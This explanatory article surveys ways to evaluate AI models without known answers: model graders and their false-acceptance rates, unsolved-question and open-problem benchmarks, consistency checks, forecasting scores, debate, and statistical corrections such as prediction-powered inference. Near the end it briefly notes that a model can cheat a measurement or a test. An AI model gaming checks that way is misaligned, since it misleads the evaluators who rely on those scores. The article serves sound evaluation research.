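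More computation can help a model grade better without any training. A model that scores a piece of work from 1 to 20 might give a 60% probability to 14 and a 40% probability to 15. A standard grader reports 14 and discards the rest. Kwok and colleagues use the average, 14.4, which can distinguish this piece from one that averages 14.2. They also repeat the grading and score several criteria separately, then average all the scores.

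They tested each change on pairs of attempts by coding agents, one successful and one failed, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader:

| Change | Correct choices before | Correct choices after |
|---|---|---|
| Finer scores | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| 16 gradings instead of one | 74.7% | 77.4% |
| Three criteria instead of one | 75.2% to 76.4% | 78.3% |

Each change helps by a few percentage points. The researchers could measure this because the coding tasks have tests that show which attempt succeeded. The gains may differ for proofs or research proposals.

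Claude Fable 5's accuracy on TASTE also rose with more reasoning, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest. It improved by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time. None of the other four models in that experiment improved consistently with more reasoning.

A grader with these error rates can still be useful for choosing among several attempts. With their full method, Kwok and colleagues selected solutions that passed 86.5% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench V2, the best result on that benchmark at the time. Choosing the wrong one of two good attempts does no harm, because either one solves the task. But when the grader has to decide whether a single proof is correct, no second attempt can make up for an error.

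## What can be measured when nobody knows the right answer?

The researchers who tested model graders could count the graders' mistakes because they had the right answers or had planted the errors themselves. When nobody knows the right answer, an evaluator has to rely on indirect evidence.

| Method | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Screening answers with models before experts check them | That a particular answer is right, once an expert confirms it | How many correct answers the screen rejected |
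| Open problems with checkable solutions | That a submitted solution works | How close a failed attempt came |
| Consistency checks | That at least one of several answers is wrong | Which one is wrong, or that consistent answers are right |
| Later outcomes | How accurate a set of forecasts was | Anything about questions that events never settle |
| Debate | Whether arguments help a judge on questions with known answers | Whether they help on other questions |
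| Labels derived from consistency | Which labels fit together best according to a model | Whether those labels reflect the intended concept |

### Questions that nobody has answered

For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. Automatic rules kept questions that were at least two years old and had many views and votes. Models then removed those that looked easy, vague or impossible to settle objectively, and people chose 500 of the remaining 7,685. Most of the 500 are about mathematics or science, but some ask for things like the title of a half-remembered science-fiction book.

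The researchers built "validators" from language models to screen the answers. A validator first guesses the question from the answer and compares its guess with the original. It then looks for factual and logical errors, and finally judges whether the whole answer is correct. The standard version runs each check three times and rejects the answer if any of them fails.

Nie and colleagues tested the validators on 500 answers to difficult exam questions with known solutions. The published percentages imply that 65 of these answers were correct. The most precise validator passed 40 answers, of which 16 were correct, and rejected the other 49 correct answers. Its accuracy was 85%, but a validator that rejected everything would have scored 87%.

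At least one model's answer passed the screen for 144 of the 500 unsolved questions. Experts and the people who asked the questions checked 91 of these and confirmed answers to 10, six of them in mathematics. Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist, which the validators did not detect.

The 10 out of 91 may understate the success rate, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right, so wrong answers are more likely to be among those checked. Depending on how many of the other 53 answers are right, the models answered between 10 and 63 of the 144 questions correctly (7% to 44%). They may also have answered other questions correctly and had those answers rejected.

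Stanford's project website, *About Unsolved Questions*, still lists 10 solved questions. GPT-5 has the most answers that passed the validators (88), but people have confirmed none of its answers, perhaps because nobody has checked them.

The number of passes is also a poor way to rank models. When the researchers ranked five models on the exam questions with each of six validators, four of the models came first under at least one. Even a confirmed answer may be weak evidence of exceptional ability, since some questions stay unanswered only because few experts have seen them.

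### Open problems with checkable solutions

For some open problems, a program can check a solution even though nobody has found one yet. The research group Epoch AI collects these in a benchmark called FrontierMath: Open Problems, which had 50 problems in July 2026. One was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows and columns, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. A program can quickly compare all 222,778 pairs of rows, but it can't try every possible grid.

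According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, an Anthropic researcher reported a solution in August 2026 and credited three people and Claude. Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI. The checker can confirm that the matrix is right, but not whose ideas led to it. In September, Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label for solutions in which AI was essential but didn't work alone.

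These checks can confirm that an object has the required properties, but they usually can't confirm that no such object exists. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that a model could submit.

Some checks also don't prove that an answer is correct. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) introduced HorizonMath with 113 mostly unsolved problems. Some of them ask for an exact formula for a number, and the grader compares the formula's value with a very precise numerical estimate. A wrong formula could still match every digit of the estimate.

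*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) avoids both limitations by requiring a proof in Lean. The benchmark has 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all open in August 2026. A model can prove either a conjecture or its negation, so false conjectures can be resolved too. Five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures and the others resolved none.

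With more attempts and larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra resolved five problems, at a total cost of more than $220,000. So a failure at $300 doesn't show that the model can't solve a problem. It also doesn't show how far the model got, because a correct argument scores nothing if the model can't express it in Lean.

Benchmarks like this also become less useful as their problems are solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release. Future models may see those solutions in training, so a fair comparison would have to leave out the solved problems.

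### Consistency checks

A program can't recognise a correct answer to most questions, but an evaluator can still compare a model's answers with each other. If a model gives an event a probability of 70% and its negation 50%, the two add up to 120%, so at least one is wrong. The evaluator doesn't need to know which one, or whether the event will happen. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposed this approach for tasks where people can't judge the answers. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) lists further rules for forecasts. For example, if one event implies another, the first can't be more likely than the second.

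In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested a more demanding rule. Suppose a news source reports a claim, and a model judges from the source's record that the source has a 60% chance of being careful. The model also gives the claim a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and a 50% chance if it isn't. Under the rule, the model should give the claim a 74% chance of being true overall (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5).

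Potash asked seven models for each of these numbers in a separate conversation, so that they couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most consistent. On average, its direct answer differed by 1.5 percentage points from the figure implied by its other answers.

Each problem had an exact correct probability, so Potash could also measure accuracy. GPT-6.1 Sol's average inconsistency was 0.08 in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), but its average error was 0.34. For probabilities near 50%, those are differences of about 2 and 8 percentage points.

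In all seven models, less consistent answers tended to be less accurate, so inconsistency was a useful warning sign. Gemini 3.8 Flash's average error was about four times as large on its most inconsistent answers as on its most consistent ones. But inconsistency didn't show whether to correct the direct answer or the implied figure. Gemini's direct answer was usually further from the truth, while Claude Haiku 5.5's implied figure had the larger average error.

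Consistent answers can all be false because the rules compare them only with each other. One model might give a 90% chance of rain tomorrow and a 10% chance of no rain, while another gives 10% and 90%. Both are consistent, but they can't both be right. A model could also pass every check of this kind by always answering 50%.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* that making forecasts consistent can make them less accurate. They tried several ways to reconcile related forecasts that GPT-5.1 had made about real events. A language model with no extra training removed every inconsistency they measured but made the forecasts about 4% less accurate. A model that they trained for the task, and that also read the reasoning behind each forecast, removed 82% to 90% of the inconsistency and improved accuracy by 9%.

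### Waiting for the outcome

Yuan and colleagues could measure accuracy because events had since settled the questions. They used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, and GPT-5.1 with a news search scored 0.152.

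A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen 30% of the time. Suppose that every event in a test has a true chance of 70%, and that one forecaster always says 70% and another always says 60%. After ten independent events, the worse forecaster would have the better score 35% of the time. The better forecaster's expected lead would reach twice its standard error only after about 340 events. Related questions, such as 30 about the same election, provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

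Forecasting tests can be large. Yuan and colleagues used 1,587 questions, and *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) scored models on more than 1,300 events. But *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that some outcomes take months or years to arrive. It is quicker to ask about past events that happened after the model's training data ends. A web search could then reveal the outcome, so Yuan and colleagues limited searches to articles published before each question. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that such leaks are hard to rule out, and says it is best to ask before the event and wait for the outcome.

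A deadline for scoring can also bias the sample. The question "Will these two countries sign a treaty by the end of 2030?" can resolve as "yes" in 2027, but it normally can't resolve as "no" until 2030 is over. An evaluator who scores only the questions settled by 2027 would therefore favour forecasters who tend to say "yes".

Other questions never resolve. Their wording may be ambiguous, or they may be about what would have happened under a policy that no government adopted. An evaluator can leave these questions out, but the score then doesn't measure how well the model answers them.

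### Debate

If no outcome will show which answer is right, an evaluator can try to make the answers easier to judge. In a debate, two models argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. The debaters have a reason to point out each other's errors, including some the judge would have missed.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three short turns. The judges were members of the public, and about half began with a false belief about the general topic.

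The judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. In a comparison group, a single copy of Claude argued for one of the statements, true or false, and answered the judge's questions. Accuracy in that group fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The benefit of debate may be smaller than these figures suggest. The debate judges started below the 50% they would have got by guessing, so about half of their improvement only brought them up to chance. The percentages imply 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the other, few enough that the difference in their final accuracy could easily be luck.

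When language models were the judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall was not statistically significant.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. For three of the five combinations of models, adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 percentage points compared with hearing only from the solver. It made no clear difference for the other two. The results suggest that the critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique helped about as much as a full debate.

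All these questions had known answers, and the results may not carry over to questions that don't. Claude may have learned from its training data which of Carro and colleagues' statements were true, which would have given one debater real facts to use. On an unsolved question, both answers may be wrong, and the judge would still have to choose one. Two copies of the same model may also share a false assumption that neither challenges. An evaluator would need known answers even to find out whether the critic was better than the judge. Elasky and colleagues say the benefit for tasks that no program can check is a hypothesis that needs more work.

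### Labels derived from consistency

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used consistency to produce labels without a judge. They gave a model a set of unlabelled items, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems, and searched for the "true" and "false" labels with the highest value of:

α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

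Mutual predictability is high if the model can confidently predict each label from all the others. A contradiction occurs, for example, when two different answers to the same problem are both labelled "true". Without a penalty for contradictions, the search might label everything "true", because identical labels are easy to predict. The constant α sets the balance between mutual predictability and the contradiction penalty.

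The researchers then trained models on these labels. On solutions to GSM8K problems, a model trained this way judged 77.0% correctly, compared with 78.1% for one trained on the correct labels. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. For picking the more helpful and harmless of two replies, the method's labels gave better results than human annotators' labels (68.0% against 65.5%).

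The method can find only concepts that the model already has and that stand out in the data. To demonstrate this, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. The method did no better than chance at predicting this person's choices, because nothing in the task pointed to that preference.

The researchers discovered this failure because they had the right labels. On a question nobody can answer, the labels might reflect what experts usually believe instead of what is true, and still be consistent and easy to predict.

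Wen and colleagues also used the method to help train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored about the same as an assistant trained with human labels. But another model grader assigned those scores, so they show only how highly that grader rated the replies.

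## How should a score from an unreliable grader be corrected and reported?

An evaluator who knows how often a grader makes each kind of mistake can work back from its score to the true one. Let p be the share of a model's answers that are right. The grader passes right answers at rate s and wrong answers at rate f, so the pass rate it reports, q, is:

q = s p + f (1 − p)

The first term covers right answers that pass, and the second covers false acceptances. Solving for p gives the correction:

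p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a grader passes 60% of a model's answers, and it passes correct answers at a rate of s = 0.95 and incorrect ones at a rate of f = 0.20. The model's estimated true accuracy is then p = (0.60 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20), or about 53%. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders.

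With these error rates, the raw score is too high for any model that is right less than 80% of the time and too low for any model that does better. Differences between models also shrink, so two models that are really 10 percentage points apart would appear 7.5 points apart, because s − f is 0.75.

An evaluator can correct the required standard instead of the score, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does. If a model has to be right at least 90% of the time, this grader should pass at least 87.5% of the model's answers, plus a margin for chance.

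### When the grader treats two models differently

Shrinking a gap doesn't change which model is ahead. But the order can reverse if the grader is more easily fooled by one model than by the other. In this example, s is 0.95 for both models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 55% | 50% |
| Wrong answers that the grader passes | 10% | 30% |
| Score from the grader | 56.8% | 62.5% |
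| Corrected with each model's own f | 55% | 50% |
| Corrected with f = 20% for both | 49% | 56.7% |

Model A is better, but the grader scores B about 6 points higher. Correcting both models' scores with the average f widens B's false lead to nearly 8 points, because the correction divides the remaining error by s − f.

Correcting two models' scores with the same grader error rates can make a wrong ranking look certain. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an example among biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but raw grades from a third model, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points (95% confidence interval 19 to 49).

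Mistral Large barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (s − f was only 0.09). Correcting with separate error rates for each model brought the estimated gap close to zero, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. When s − f is this small, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for a better formula.

### Estimating the error rates

To estimate s and f, experts mark a sample of answers that the grader has also marked. Suppose they find 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and the grader passed 95 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. The estimates are then 0.95 and 0.20, but another sample would give slightly different numbers. The standard error of the corrected score is approximately:

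√[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)

Here n is the number of answers marked only by the grader, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the experts' sample. With n = 1,000, the corrected score is 53%, give or take 7 points. The raw score would be 60%, give or take 3 points, which looks more precise but is centred on the wrong number. Even with unlimited grades from the automatic grader, the margin on the corrected score would be almost 6 points, because the experts' sample limits how precisely s and f can be estimated.

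If the experts had ignored the grader and marked 200 randomly chosen answers themselves, the margin would also have been about 7 points. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that a grader equally good at recognising right and wrong answers must be correct at least 85% of the time before this correction can beat direct marking by experts. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

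### Why old error rates may not fit new models

Evaluators would save a lot of work if they could measure s and f once and reuse them for each new model. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) tested whether such reuse works on 35 coding agents that used the same basic software with different models and settings. Three model graders read the agents' patches for 250 SWE-bench Verified issues, and Li compared the graders' verdicts with the test results.

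The error rates varied widely, with GPT-6 Sol accepting 2% of one agent's failed patches and 69% of another's. All three graders tended to accept a larger share of failed patches from agents that solved more issues, even when Li compared patches for the same issue. Li found the same pattern across eight configurations of a different coding agent.

Li then looked at 20 pairs of older and newer versions. Estimating the difference between the versions from the raw grades gave an average error of 3.8 points. Correcting the newer version's score with the older version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points.

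Li's results depend on the tests, which also reject some correct patches. If strong agents write more correct patches that the tests reject, some of the apparent false acceptances were correct verdicts. Li had not yet had people review the patches independently.

A grader's error rates can also change with the tasks. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used two model graders to estimate the share of wrong labels in ImageNet-Hard, an image benchmark. The corrected estimate ranged from 37% to 58%, depending on which of four sets of ImageNet images the error rates came from. The estimate from human labels was 36%.

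### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines many cheap grades with a few trusted ones and doesn't need separate estimates of s and f. Suppose a model grader marks 10,000 answers and passes 60% of them. Experts mark a random 200 of the same answers and pass 53%, while the grader passed 61% of those 200. The grader was 8 points too generous on the sample, so the estimate for all 10,000 answers is 60 − 8 = 52%. In general:

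estimate = average cheap grade on all answers + average of (trusted grade − cheap grade) on the sample

The corrected score can be more accurate than the experts' 53% alone. The grader passed a slightly larger share of the sample than of the full set, which suggests that good answers were slightly overrepresented in the sample. The method therefore lowers the experts' figure by one point.

If the grader is poor, this adjustment mostly adds noise. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the adjustment by a weight that is close to zero when the grader's marks and the experts' marks are only weakly correlated. With the best weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one based on the experts' marks alone. For pass-or-fail grades, PPI++ is also more precise than the first correction, according to a comparison in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).

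This correction requires experts to mark answers from every new model, and the marked sample has to resemble the rest of the answers. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate is biased if the sample contains a different share of right answers than the rest. The first correction still works when the shares differ, but only if s and f stay the same. On Fiedler's biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

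### How much expert work a grader can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how much expert marking such methods can save. The limit depends on ρ, the correlation between the grader's marks and the experts'. Even with unlimited marks from the grader, each expert mark can count for at most 1/(1 − ρ²) expert marks used alone. If the grader's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers, ρ² is at most one half, so experts must still mark at least half as many answers as they would without the grader.

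The saving in expert marks tends to shrink as models improve. For a model that is right 53% of the time, the grader with s = 0.95 and f = 0.20 could make an estimate from 200 expert marks as precise as one from about 480 expert marks alone. The limit of two doesn't apply here, because the grader is right 88% of the time. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the same 200 marks could match the precision of only about 300. That model makes so few mistakes that more than half of the answers the grader rejects are right.

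The proof assumes that:

- the trusted and cheap grades are pass or fail
- experts mark a random sample
- the estimate is unbiased and uses only the grades, not the content of the questions
- the grader agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right.

The last condition is plausible when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. When judging is much easier, the saving can be larger, and a grader that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of expert marks needed by a factor of up to four. In experiments on two benchmarks, though, the factor stayed below two even when the grader was somewhat better than the model. It exceeded two only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

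Later work has mostly tried to relax the assumption that experts mark a random sample of answers. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) have experts mark mainly the answers whose grades are hardest to predict. The method updates its predictions after each mark, and gives more weight to answers that were unlikely to be selected so that the uneven sampling doesn't bias the result. On eight datasets, it usually beat an earlier method that considered items in a fixed order and couldn't return to one it had skipped. But it was sometimes less precise than ordinary prediction-powered inference or a plain random sample. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simpler method, which uses the automatic scores to organise an ordinary sample for people to mark.

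Adding graders helps little if they make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent graders.

A grader also replaces fewer trusted labels when comparing two versions of an agent. In Li's study, with trusted labels on 80 tasks, a grader narrowed the confidence interval by only 5%, about as much as labelling nine more tasks would have. Two versions of an agent succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks, so a grader can help only by identifying the few on which they differ.

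### Rankings instead of scores

Moritz Hardt, one of the three researchers who proved the limit, argues that benchmarks are better at ranking models than at measuring them. A score depends on which tasks the benchmark's makers chose and how strict the grader is, but these choices may affect every model in much the same way. In 2019, when researchers built a new test set for the image benchmark ImageNet, models scored well below their original accuracy but stayed in almost the same order. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt believes benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress anyway.

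But graders rarely treat every model alike, and Dorner and colleagues show that the ranking can even come out backwards.

Suppose a grader marks 100 true-or-false questions using its own answers, 80 of which are right. Model A answers those 80 and 5 others correctly, while Model B answers the same 80 and 10 others correctly. A shares 15 of the grader's mistakes, so the grader gives it 95. B shares only 10, so it gets 90, and a perfect model would get 80. In a more realistic test, Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers to grade ten leading models on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. The models' ranking changed considerably, although 79% of Llama's answers were right.

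Rankings are more reliable when the models are far apart in performance. In Li's study, the graders' rankings of all 35 agents broadly agreed with the tests, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.79. But when the three graders each compared the 20 version pairs, eight of the 60 comparisons showed a clear improvement that the tests couldn't confirm. A ranking also doesn't show whether the best model is good enough for a particular job, which is often what a buyer needs to know.

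### Leaders that the tests can't separate

Close rankings are unreliable even when a program does the grading. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) studied the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified as of 1 September 2026. The top ten were within 3.6 points of each other, and adjacent agents typically differed by 0.2 to 0.4 points. With 500 tasks, their method could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more.

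The errors in the tests were also larger than these gaps. The stronger tests from SWE-ABS rejected between 10.8% and 23.2% of the patches that had passed, depending on the agent. Using them instead of the original tests reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had different scores. Removing the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the order of neighbours was mostly noise. (Dong and colleagues treat the stronger tests as correct, although some of their rejections are mistakes.)

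Better tests still helped separate the top agents from the rest. The researchers sorted the 30 agents into tiers, groups whose members the benchmark can't tell apart. The top tier had 23 agents with the original tests and five with the stronger ones. Publishing tiers instead of ranks would stop readers from treating a gap of 0.3 points as a real lead.

### Graded credit

A pass-or-fail grade also hides differences between systems that all pass. If the task is to speed up a program, the test may measure the running time, compare it with a limit and then discard the measurement. Dong and colleagues propose keeping it and scoring each solution as:

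log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)

J is the measured quantity, such as speed. J_base is its starting value, and J_ref is its value for a strong reference solution. If the reference makes a program 4 times as fast, a solution that makes it twice as fast scores 0.5, one that matches the reference scores 1, and one that makes it 16 times as fast scores 2. Scores can't fall below 0 or rise above 3, and a solution that fails the correctness checks gets 0.

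The researchers tried this on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests. When they counted a pass as matching the median human contestant, the top ten models formed a single tier. Graded credit separated them into three tiers. Raising the pass mark to the winning human score separated the newest models into two tiers, but 89% of the older models then scored zero on every task, so the benchmark could no longer compare them.

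In another experiment, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. On one of these tasks, every solution passed, but Claude's typically ran 10.9 times as fast as the original program, while the others' typically ran only 1.3 times as fast. With three attempts per task, the results are better evidence about individual tasks than about which model is best overall.

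Graded credit works only on tasks with a quantity to measure. Only 18 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks compare a quantity with a limit, and none of the 30 sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks do. Graded credit also didn't help on MLE-bench, a machine-learning benchmark whose pass-or-fail grades already separated the leaders. A model can cheat to improve a measurement, as it can to pass a test, so the correctness checks still matter.

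### What to publish with a score

Readers need to know whether a score is raw or corrected and, if corrected, where the error rates came from and whether the margin of error includes the uncertainty in them. Fiedler recommends reporting s, f and s − f for each model in a comparison, so that readers can see whether the grader treated the models alike.

A report should give the grader's false-acceptance and false-rejection rates as well as its overall accuracy, because the two rates show which way the score is likely to be wrong. Suppose a model is right half the time and a grader agrees with experts on 90% of its answers. The model will score 60% if all of the grader's mistakes are false acceptances, but 40% if they are all false rejections.

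Benchmark makers should also publish their audits, with a verdict on each task, so that others can check the findings and recalculate old scores. Without OpenAI's verdicts on SWE-Bench Pro, for example, the best model's score on the tasks the engineers considered sound could be anywhere from 70% to 100%. Ganhotra wants companies to meet the same standard for their private benchmarks. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark but disclosed nothing about the benchmark's contents or how the company had checked it.

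A second score, computed only on the tasks that pass an audit, shows how much the faulty tasks affect the result. It shouldn't replace the original score, because the remaining tasks may be easier or harder than the full set, and a smaller set gives a less precise estimate.

Finally, a grader should be able to return "cannot be graded" when the request is ambiguous, the software times out or the experts can't agree. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, fails 25, and the other 15 can't be graded. Leaving those 15 out gives a score of 71%, and counting them as failures gives 60%. If the evaluator reports the number of passes, failures and ungraded tasks, readers can see that the true figure is between 60% and 75%. The reasons why tasks couldn't be graded also matter. Dorner and colleagues warn that abstentions can bias the results if the grader abstains more often on answers from better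 or worse models.
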